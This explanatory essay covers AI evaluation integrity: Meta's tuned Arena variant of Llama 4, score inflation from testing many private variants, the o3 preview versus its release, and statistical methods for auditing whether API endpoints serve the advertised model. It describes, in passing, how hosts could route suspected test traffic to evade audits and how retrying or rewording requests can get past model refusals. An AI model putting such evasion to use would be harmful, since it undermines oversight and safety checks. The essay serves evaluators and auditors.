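Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was not a neutral witness, but his account fits what testers had already found.

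### Twenty-seven private variants

Arena also let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. It told developers each model's score privately and published the score only if the developer released the model. To find out how much developers gained from this, Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

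To count the anonymous models, the researchers collected another 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images had 16 more from Meta.

Singh and colleagues then simulated a developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score. The variants scored 1200 on average. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 50 points after 20 variants in one passage, but about 100 points after 10 variants in a summary. By the best-of-n arithmetic for hand-picked chips, the smaller gain requires a standard deviation of about 27 points in the scores, and the larger gain requires about 65. The simulation therefore can't show how much a real developer gains unless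 we know how much that developer's variants differ in score.

They also tried it on the real site, using models from Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked.

| Models submitted to Arena | Higher score | Lower score | Other models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1069 | 1052 | 4 |
| Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B | 1097 | 1059 | 9 |

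The identical copies' scores differed only by chance. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so two copies of the same model would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four. A developer that submitted both and kept the better score would still have moved ahead of four competitors without improving the model.

The 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, because with margins of error that size, equally good models would differ by that much only about three times in 100. Voters probably did prefer one version, though luck may have widened the gap.

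### Luck and real improvement

A variant can win because it is better or because it was lucky with its voters. Suppose a developer tests 20 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance in the voting adds an error that also has a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-scoring variant will appear to be 26 points better than the typical one, but about half of that lead is luck and will disappear when new people vote. If the developer had submitted 20 identical copies, the highest-scoring copy would still appear to lead by about 19 points, entirely because of luck.

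Arena made this distinction in its defence. *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note on the simulation, objects that Singh and colleagues mixed up the two kinds of gain and chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena's *Our response* puts the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It argues that any further gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

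The figure of 11 points seems reasonable for 3,000 votes, but chance matters more with fewer votes. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the same 50 tests would gain about 19 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum at which Arena now lists a model. A 19-point lead means winning only about 53 percent of battles, but it could move a model up several places where scores are close.

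Arena is right that picking a better variant is legitimate, as long as the developer releases the one it picked. Meta didn't, so even if the score of 1417 was accurate, people who downloaded Maverick didn't benefit from the better variant.

A variant may also score well because of how its answers are presented. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that Arena's voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. A developer that chooses among 27 variants by their votes may therefore get the one with the most appealing layout. Willison wanted Arena to publish how many variants a developer had tried and how they had all scored, which would let readers judge this for themselves.

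Private testing can also supply training data. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to testing three, the share of Arena's prompts that they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, and its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that scores on Arena itself would rise as much. That objection is fair, but training on thousands of real voters' questions probably raises Arena scores at least somewhat.

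The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena had favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues thought only some developers knew that they could test many variants. Arena said its policy had been public since March 2024, that anyone could submit as many models as Arena had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Large companies may simply have had more models to submit, but the same policy still helps them more than a small laboratory, which gains nothing from permission to test 27 models if it has finished only one.

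### Arena's rules now

Arena has since closed the loophole that Meta used. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets rules for developers that want a launch-day score for a model they have so far offered only on Arena. The developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and publicly promise to release it within two weeks. If Arena finds that the released model differs, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. The developer must then keep the model available for at least 30 days.

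Arena also has a rule to deal with lucky scores. If people voted on a model before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. Arena originally planned to do this only for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel.

Developers may still test several variants privately, and Arena still shares the results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Fresh votes remove the part of a lead that came from luck, so the current rules are mostly enough for a reader who only wants an accurate score for the released model. But she still can't find out how many attempts it took to find a variant that Arena's voters liked.

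### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, in December 2024 and released it the following April. The research group Epoch AI and the nonprofit ARC Prize both tested the released model, and it scored much lower than the version previewed in December.

| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Release, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics problems) | 25.2% | about 10% |
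| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 76%, or 88% with far more computation | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium |

OpenAI measured the preview's FrontierMath score itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the score and reports that OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became known only on the day of the announcement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI, which developed FrontierMath, published its own result for the released model on April 18.

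To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or let the model compute for longer, and pointed out that its own evaluation used a newer version of the test. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) adds that OpenAI's own December results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. OpenAI had published a figure close to what customers would get, but the higher one made the headlines. Since both the model and the test had changed, nobody can say how much of the gap came from the model.

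The ARC-AGI results are more useful here because ARC Prize tested both the preview of o3 and the released version. The preview scored 88 percent using 172 times as much computation as it used for its lower score, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists what OpenAI said had changed by April. The release was a different model that could also read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Customers could not buy as much computation as the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the release on it directly.

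More computation alone might have closed part of the gap, but ARC Prize couldn't find out how much. At high effort, the released o3 answered only 37 of 100 puzzles before it failed or ran out of time. It got 82 percent of those right, but it tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first, so ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. Depending on the 63 missing answers, the full score could have been from 30 to 93 percent. At medium effort, only seven answers were missing. Getting all seven right would have raised the score only to 60 percent, well below the preview's 76.

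ARC Prize had measured the preview honestly and, as far as anyone knows, correctly. It couldn't test the product in December because the product didn't exist yet. OpenAI confirmed the difference when it released o3, and ARC Prize added a note to its old article the same day. This was better than Meta's conduct, but people who had read about the 88 percent score in December had to check again four months later to learn that they couldn't buy the model that earned it.

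### Early checkpoints in 2026

An early version can also be worse than the released one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Some evaluators had tested an earlier checkpoint, whose hacking skills were very close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated.

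Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated the two versions and combined about 15 benchmarks. The sceptics had been right about the checkpoint but wrong about the version the partners were using, which the paper estimated was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills, compared with about three months for GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested both checkpoints on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The earlier one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one, which the partners had received, in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. This gap alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable models would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities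 advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Together with Epoch AI's index, these results leave little doubt that the checkpoint had improved.

When evaluators are looking for dangerous abilities, testing a version weaker than the released model is a more serious mistake than testing a stronger one. A government that relies on the weaker version's results may underestimate what the released model can do, while a customer misled by a stronger version's scores wastes some money on a disappointing chatbot. The obvious remedy is to retest the released model, as the institute did.

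Evaluators can at least say which version they tested. In April 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for a week, with OpenAI's filter for biological content turned off. It reported its main results under the name "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" and declined to draw a conclusion about how reliably the model would refuse harmful requests after release.

Developers face the same problem with their own figures. In 2024, OpenAI tested a near-final checkpoint of its o1 model as well as the released version. *Scope of testing*, a part of its safety documentation, argues that the earlier results still applied because the later changes were small improvements in following formats and instructions. The argument is plausible, but readers have to trust OpenAI's description of the changes.

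In September 2026, hours after announcing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed five figures in the announcement, including the rate at which the model made things up, first given as 4.2 percent. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that most results vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. OpenAI said the corrected figures were its best estimate for the model that customers could use. That is the right thing to report, but a two-point lead over a competitor means little if a different checkpoint or run could reverse it.

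### How far the comparison with a golden sample goes

The experimental Maverick resembled a golden sample in the way that matters most to a buyer, because Meta supplied a version that scored better on the test than the one it released, and people judged the product by the better score. But Meta had tuned that version for the test, so it was closer to Nokian's special test tyres than to a graphics card picked from the production line. The o3 preview, by contrast, used extra computation, which was like the faster speed setting on MSI's review cards, except that MSI's customers could switch to that setting themselves.

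Copies of a model have no manufacturing variation because every copy of a checkpoint contains exactly the same numbers. A developer that runs them all in the same way therefore has no unusually good copy to send to a tester. Test scores can still vary, because a model may answer the same question differently each time and different people vote on the answers. Repeating the test reduces this error, but not the error from testing a hand-picked graphics card.

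An AI developer that finds the best of 20 model variants can give it to every customer at no extra manufacturing cost, whereas a chip maker that finds one unusually fast processor in 20 still has to sell the other 19. If the developer releases that best variant, customers get the performance reflected in its test score, except for the part of the score that was due to luck.

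## Checking that a public AI endpoint serves the advertised model

Even if a developer releases the same model that earned a score, customers may get something else because many use it through another company. When a model's weights are public, several companies may sell access to it under the same name, each through its own endpoint (a hosted instance that customers reach through an API). A host can save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights less precisely) or cutting off long answers. It can also make mistakes in its software. Customers see only the answers, so they can't examine the model directly the way they could take apart a graphics card.

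### Anonymous accounts

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and their hosts, does something close to secret shopping. Every six hours it measures how fast endpoints respond, using a mix of anonymous accounts, accounts with credits, and keys that hosts issue for benchmarking. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, whenever its main account isn't anonymous, it registers a separate anonymous one to check that the host isn't manipulating the results.

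Artificial Analysis sends identical requests to an endpoint from its main account and from a test account that it has created and used as any developer would. If the results differ materially, the company investigates before drawing conclusions.

Speed comparisons call for caution because an endpoint slows down when many customers use it at once. Suppose the main account receives 200 words a second and the test account 150. A single pair of requests proves little, since the server may have been busier the second time. But if the company sends 20 pairs in random order and the main account is faster in every one, luck alone would produce that result only about once in a million attempts.

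Artificial Analysis's terms forbid hosts from serving its traffic differently, whether they identify it by account, IP address, request content or timing. A host may not reserve special hardware for the tests, run them on a less crowded server than customers get, or use a different model or level of quantization. The host must confirm which version and precision it is serving if Artificial Analysis asks.

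If Artificial Analysis reasonably suspects a breach, it can withhold the results, or measure again from an ordinary account and publish those figures instead. It can also remove the endpoint, suspend the host from all its rankings and tell the public why. It can't fine anyone, but a host that loses its place could lose business, because customers read these rankings.

Unlike a shopper paying cash, the anonymous account could be identified by the timing and content of its requests. A host that knows the main account could look for another customer who sends the identical request at about the same time. Artificial Analysis also publishes its schedule and the Google data centre region it tests from. If the test accounts use the same schedule and region, their false names won't protect them much. Sending the second request hours later, from somewhere else, would help, although the server might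 then be more or less busy.

Comparing the responses two accounts receive also can't expose a host that serves everyone the same poor version of the model. To detect that, the tester needs to compare the host's responses with those from a good copy.

### A reference copy

In August 2026 Artificial Analysis launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares endpoints with a copy of the model that the company runs. The company downloads the official weights, follows the developer's recommended settings and publishes its set-up. It then gives its own copy and each endpoint the same three tests, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*.

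| Test | Questions or tasks | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 500 | 3 |
| Hard academic questions | 250 | 10 |
| Reasoning over long documents | 25 | 25 |

In tool calling, the model asks other software to do something, such as search a database. Artificial Analysis averages the repeats of each test, expresses the result as a percentage of the reference copy's score, and averages the three percentages. It calculates a 95 percent confidence interval from the variation between repeats and the uncertainty in the reference score. An endpoint counts as significantly different only if the whole interval lies above or below 100 percent. About one in 40 endpoints that serve the advertised model should still look significantly worse by chance.

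In the first results, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that some endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent on the tool-calling test, only 59 percent of the reference copy's score of 37 percent. If one of those endpoints matched the reference on the other two tests, its overall index would be 86.

The strictest hosts of another model, GLM-5.2, cut off answers before the model had finished reasoning, and their endpoints got half the reference score or less on the academic questions. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

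An endpoint could have the right weights and still score low, so a low score doesn't show that the host swapped the model. Artificial Analysis attributes the differences in tool calling to how hosts read and format the model's requests. The customer gets worse results either way, but if the weights are right, the fix may be as simple as raising the limit on answer length.

The method works only for models with downloadable weights, and running them can take a lot of hardware. For Meta's Muse Spark Open, the reference copy needed 16 Nvidia GB200 chips. Testing an endpoint also takes a lot of work, since the long-document test alone involves 625 attempts, each with about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to read. Artificial Analysis therefore dates its results and updates them from time to time, and a host can change its endpoint between updates.

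### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor who only wants to know whether an endpoint runs the right model doesn't need to grade thousands of answers, but asking the model what it is doesn't work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually named their family and developer but rarely gave their size or precision correctly. A host can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to claim another name.

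A better method is to send the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy of the model, then test whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. For example, an auditor might ask each one ten times to name a fruit.

| | Apple | Mango |
|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | 9 | 1 |
| Endpoint | 3 | 7 |

If the endpoint and the reference copy are the same model, it doesn't matter which answer came from which. The auditor can shuffle the 20 answers, split them into two piles of ten and count the apples in each. Only about one shuffle in 50 produces a gap of six apples or more, so the endpoint is probably running something different. If the reference copy had said "apple" eight times and the endpoint six, the gap would not be evidence of a different model, because 63 percent of shuffles produce one at least that large. This is why small changes to a model are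 hard to detect.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adapts this idea to longer answers, which are rarely identical. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they match. The distance between two sets of answers is the sum of the average similarities within each set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. With the fruit, two answers from the reference copy match 80 percent of the time, two from the endpoint 53 percent, and one from each 34 percent, so the distance is 0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.65. It would be about zero for two sets from the same model. As before, shuffling the answers shows how often chance would produce a distance that large.

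With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77 percent chance of detecting a model that the researchers had quantized or given a watermark (a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written). It was much less likely to detect a mild reduction to 16-bit precision.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints run by nine companies, all offering versions of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights, even though the test accepted either of two common levels of precision. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and all of those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together.ai, though the researchers say they did not share the results with any of the hosts before publishing.

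Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a programming test, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

One problem with this approach is that a customer who sends the same prompt ten times looks like an auditor. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the endpoint only once. They use 100 ordinary questions from real conversations and have a local copy of the model answer each one 100 times. They score every answer by how predictable its words are to the local copy, then rank the endpoint's answer among the 100 local answers to the same question.

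If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 questions, about ten answers should fall in each tenth. If 30 fall in the least predictable tenth, the endpoint is probably running something else.

The ranking test was also less sensitive to trivial differences. One host's software dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character. Model Equality Testing flagged this every time, while the ranking test rarely did. But neither test reliably detected 8-bit quantization, even when the host applied it to every answer.

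### Detecting changes over time

An endpoint can pass an audit and change the following week, much as a manufacturer can switch to slower parts in an SSD after the reviews are published. An auditor can detect such a change by comparing the endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. This doesn't require a reference copy of the model, so it also works for closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights.

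The cheapest method uses log probabilities. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token before producing one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record these values. The values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because servers process requests in batches. The researchers therefore compare averages.

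They tested the method on 290 altered copies of small models, some with only a tiny change. Given one altered and one unaltered copy, the method rated the altered one more suspicious about 92 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for Model Equality Testing. But only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, returned log probabilities.

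*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the endpoint's answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. At the temperature zero setting, a model should always choose the most probable token, but with a near tie, tiny fluctuations in the computer's arithmetic determine which one the endpoint returns, so the answer varies between requests. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the endpoint then returns only one of the two.

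The auditor first finds five such prompts by trial and error, and later sends each of them three times per check. If the tie is exact, an unchanged model gives the same answer to a prompt all three times in one check out of four, so one prompt isn't enough. It would do so for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
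| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a reference copy, or older answers from the same endpoint | Under $1 per audit, or $146 a year if hourly | Mild quantization |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The weights and a computer to run them | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers per audit | Most 8-bit quantization |
| Log-probability tracking | An API that returns log probabilities | $0.14 a year if hourly | Changes that don't affect the first token |
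| B3IT | Answers, and prompts with near-ties | $2.20 a year if hourly | Endpoints without such prompts or with hidden reasoning |

The yearly costs are based on the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Neither of the last two methods shows what has changed or whether the answers are worse, so an evaluator could sensibly run a cheap method all the time and pay for a fuller test only when the cheap one flags a possible change.

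### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin, Le Merrer and their colleagues used log probabilities to track 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They compared each day's 24 readings with the previous 24. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

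They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They tracked some endpoints for longer than others, so the fairest comparison is changes per endpoint per year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
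| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 189 | 37 | 0.86 |

OpenAI's clean record is probably not luck. The researchers observed its endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, and at the average rate they would have seen about six changes. If changes happen independently, an average provider would have less than a 1 in 300 chance of having none in that time. DeepSeek's record means almost nothing, because it covers one endpoint for about a month.

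Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights. Each host decides how to run these models, so their behavior can change even though the developer's file stays the same.

The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four denied making a change or confirmed a particular one, so the changes remain suspected. At least one suspected change may have been trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text.

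Chauvin, Lalanne and their colleagues used B3IT to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. They confirmed the cause of one from Together AI's public changelog. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. It had announced the switch, but a customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model and getting the new one's answers.

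Another confirmed change involved only the hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares an endpoint's answers to a fixed set of prompts every few hours. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about the host Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware provider. Among several Kimi K2 endpoints tracked the month before, the one run by the model's developer, Moonshot, stayed completely stable, while DeepInfra's triggered an alarm at nearly every check.

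### Changes that nobody intended

A provider can also make its own model worse by accident. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that three bugs lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models between August and early September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poor responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice.

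According to a notice quoted by Willison (2025), one of the bugs affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4. It affected a small percentage of requests at first and 16 percent at its peak. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money at busy times. The company replied that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load" (Willison, 2025).

Outside monitoring might not have caught this quickly. If a bug affects 1 percent of requests, an auditor who sends three requests a day has about a 3 percent chance of hitting it that day. Even if the bug affects 16 percent of requests, the chance is only 41 percent, and one odd answer might not trigger an alarm.

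In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in its coding tool and related products, and states that the API was unaffected. Even a perfect monitor of the API would therefore have missed the problem.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort so that users would wait less. On March 26 it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding the model's earlier reasoning. On April 16 it added an instruction to write shorter answers, which turned out to lower scores on one test by 3 percent.

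Anthropic had told users about the lower effort setting, and its tests before release had not shown that the instruction would do harm. Still, Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt the company had dismissed their complaints. An evaluator who wants to know what programmers get from such a tool has to test the tool itself as well as the model's API.

### What these checks can't settle

A provider that wants to deceive an auditor can send suspected test traffic, such as well-known benchmark questions, to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ordinary questions from an ordinary-looking account make tests harder to recognise, but not impossible. XDA Developers used a disguised benchmark app to show that the OnePlus 5 treated benchmarks differently, and auditors can reword their questions for the same purpose.

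The provider could also use the cheaper model for only some requests, chosen at random. Cai and colleagues found that when a fifth of the answers came from a quantized model, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance.

An auditor can respond by sending more requests. If a share *s* of requests goes to the cheaper model, and an answer from that model is recognisable with probability *q*, the auditor needs about 3 ÷ (*s* × *q*) requests for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to a small model quantized to 4 bits. With a well-chosen prompt, *q* was 42 percent, so if a tenth of requests went to the quantized version, the auditor would need about 72 requests. With a poor prompt, *q* was 6 percent, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5 percent, so more requests would hardly have helped.

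Newer tests are better at detecting substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that uses 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents, though the auditor still needs the advertised model's weights. When a substitute model produced a tenth of the answers, the audit had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. Honest hosts also run the same model in slightly different ways, which could trigger false alarms, but the false alarm rate was no more than 7 percent on any of 26 honest endpoints.

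For closed models, auditors can sometimes use the developer's own API as the reference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of "shadow APIs", which are unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. They did not contact the sellers during the audit, because a warning could have changed what the endpoints served.

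Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a test that identifies models by their answers. On medical exam questions, Google's own API for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent, while the resold versions scored about 37 percent. This is strong evidence that those customers weren't getting what Google sells, though a low score alone can't show which model they got. Some of the 187 papers may contain conclusions about a model that the researchers never tested.

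But nobody outside Google has a reference for Google's own API. Outsiders can detect when a closed model changes, but they can't confirm which model the endpoint served to begin with. If a developer evaluated one version and sold another from the first day, no monitor would detect a change. Testers could expose the difference between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick because Meta had let them download one.

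A provider that cooperates can offer technical proof of which model it is running. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a protected area and certify which software and weights are running there. In a test by Cai and colleagues, this reduced a busy server's maximum token output by less than 3 percent. The customer then has to trust the chip maker instead of the host.

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose using cryptography to check the calculations behind a small, selected share of requests. Their method needs no special hardware and slowed the service by less than 1 percent.

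With either method, the developer of a closed model could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights that an evaluator had tested. Customers could then check, without seeing the weights, that the endpoint was running the same file.

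## What testing through a public API can and cannot show

Even if an endpoint serves exactly the model its developer advertises, an evaluator with a customer's account can answer only some of her questions. She has black-box access, meaning that she can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's weights or internal activity. She also can't test the model until it is released, and then only with its safeguards on.

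| Question | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| How good, how fast and how expensive is the product for a customer? | A public account |
| Which requests does it refuse? | A public account |
| Has it changed? | A public account, used repeatedly |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | A version with the safeguards off |
| How did it reason before it answered? | The full reasoning, which many products hide or shorten |
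| What inside the model causes a behaviour? | The weights or the internal activity |
| What will the next model be able to do? | A version from before the release |
| What do models do inside the company? | Internal records and staff |

### What a public account can measure

Testing through an ordinary account is the best way to find out what customers get, because the evaluator runs into the same filters, delays and limits. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine tests, ranging from simulated office projects to 3,000 knowledge questions. Each model makes 6,252 attempts, including repeats, and the software retries a failed request up to 30 times. A model may lose points if every available API blocks a question. The company says the effect is too small to matter. In a test of a product, the deduction is fair because a customer wouldn't get an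 answer either.

Artificial Analysis also calculates what the index costs to run from the token counts each provider reports. Customers can't get this from a price list, because a model that is cheap per token may use many more tokens for the same job. Public accounts are enough to measure speed, as the company does, and to detect changes, as Chauvin and colleagues did.

Refusals are also easy to test. The UK AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, sometimes refused to work out how a program functioned. The Decoder reported that trying again was enough to get past the refusal, which any customer could have discovered.

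OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its own set of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider could check this roughly with her own prompts, and she should also check what happens when a user keeps rewording a refused request. If each rewording had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, a user who tried ten would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. The real figure could be much lower, because similar requests tend to get similar answers and OpenAI may notice the attempts.

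### What large tests cost

The AI Security Institute tests models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. According to The Decoder, one attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Separate, smaller tasks cost about $15 each with Opus 4.6 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

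Costs rise quickly when an evaluator wants a precise figure. If a model succeeds about half the time, 100 attempts give a margin of error of 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 2,400 attempts. At the prices for the smaller tasks, those attempts would cost about $36,000 with Opus 4.6 and $670 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Providers also limit how much an account can use in a given time. At a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, one attempt of 100 million tokens would take almost 17 hours, and ten attempts would take about a week. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that such limits can prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. An evaluator can ask for a higher limit, but she may have to explain why she needs it, and then the provider knows who is testing.

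### The product is more than the model

In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. If an evaluator asks Fable to write a program that attacks a server and it refuses, she learns how Fable responds to that request, but almost nothing about what the underlying model can do or what Mythos would do for an approved customer.

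Two customers can also get different behaviour from the same named product. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk. An evaluator who sends hundreds of such requests from an anonymous account might well be classed as higher risk, and would then measure a stricter product than most customers get. Approved security specialists can get a more permissive version of GPT-6.2, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

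Some products also send certain requests to a second model, for example because the first one is expensive or the topic is sensitive. In June 2026 people disputed how to rank such products against single models. Suppose a product uses a strong model that gets 90 percent of questions right, but sends sensitive questions to a weaker model that gets 60 percent right. The product scores 88.5 percent on a general test where 5 percent of the questions go to the weaker model, and 69 percent on a biology test where 70 percent do. A reader might conclude that the strong model is bad at biology, although it answered only 30 percent of the biology questions.

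Both scores are correct for a customer who gets the same combination of models, so there is no good reason to exclude such entries from a ranking of products. But the ranking should label them as scores for a combination and, ideally, list how many requests each model answered. The provider can change the score by changing only the rule for handing over requests.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

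If a model tested through a public API breaks into a test network, the test shows that it can break into that network. If it fails, it may still have the ability. A filter may have blocked a step, the model may have run out of tokens, or a better prompt might have worked.

The earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 of the 32 steps on average. The model was unreliable, but its three successes still matter because an attacker can usually try again after a failure.

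Failures are weak evidence of inability, even when no filter interferes. A model with a 20 percent success rate would still fail 12 times in a row about 7 percent of the time. Token limits make failure more likely. The institute's February 2026 estimate of how quickly hacking skills were improving assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An attempt on a cyber range can use 40 times as many.

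An evaluator with a public account can rule out some of these explanations. She can raise the token limit, reword the prompt and give the model a harmless task of similar difficulty, such as finding an ordinary bug in a program instead of a security hole. If the model does well on the harmless task and fails on the sensitive one, she should suspect the safeguards. If it fails on both, it probably lacks the skill, though she can't be sure that she has found the best prompt.

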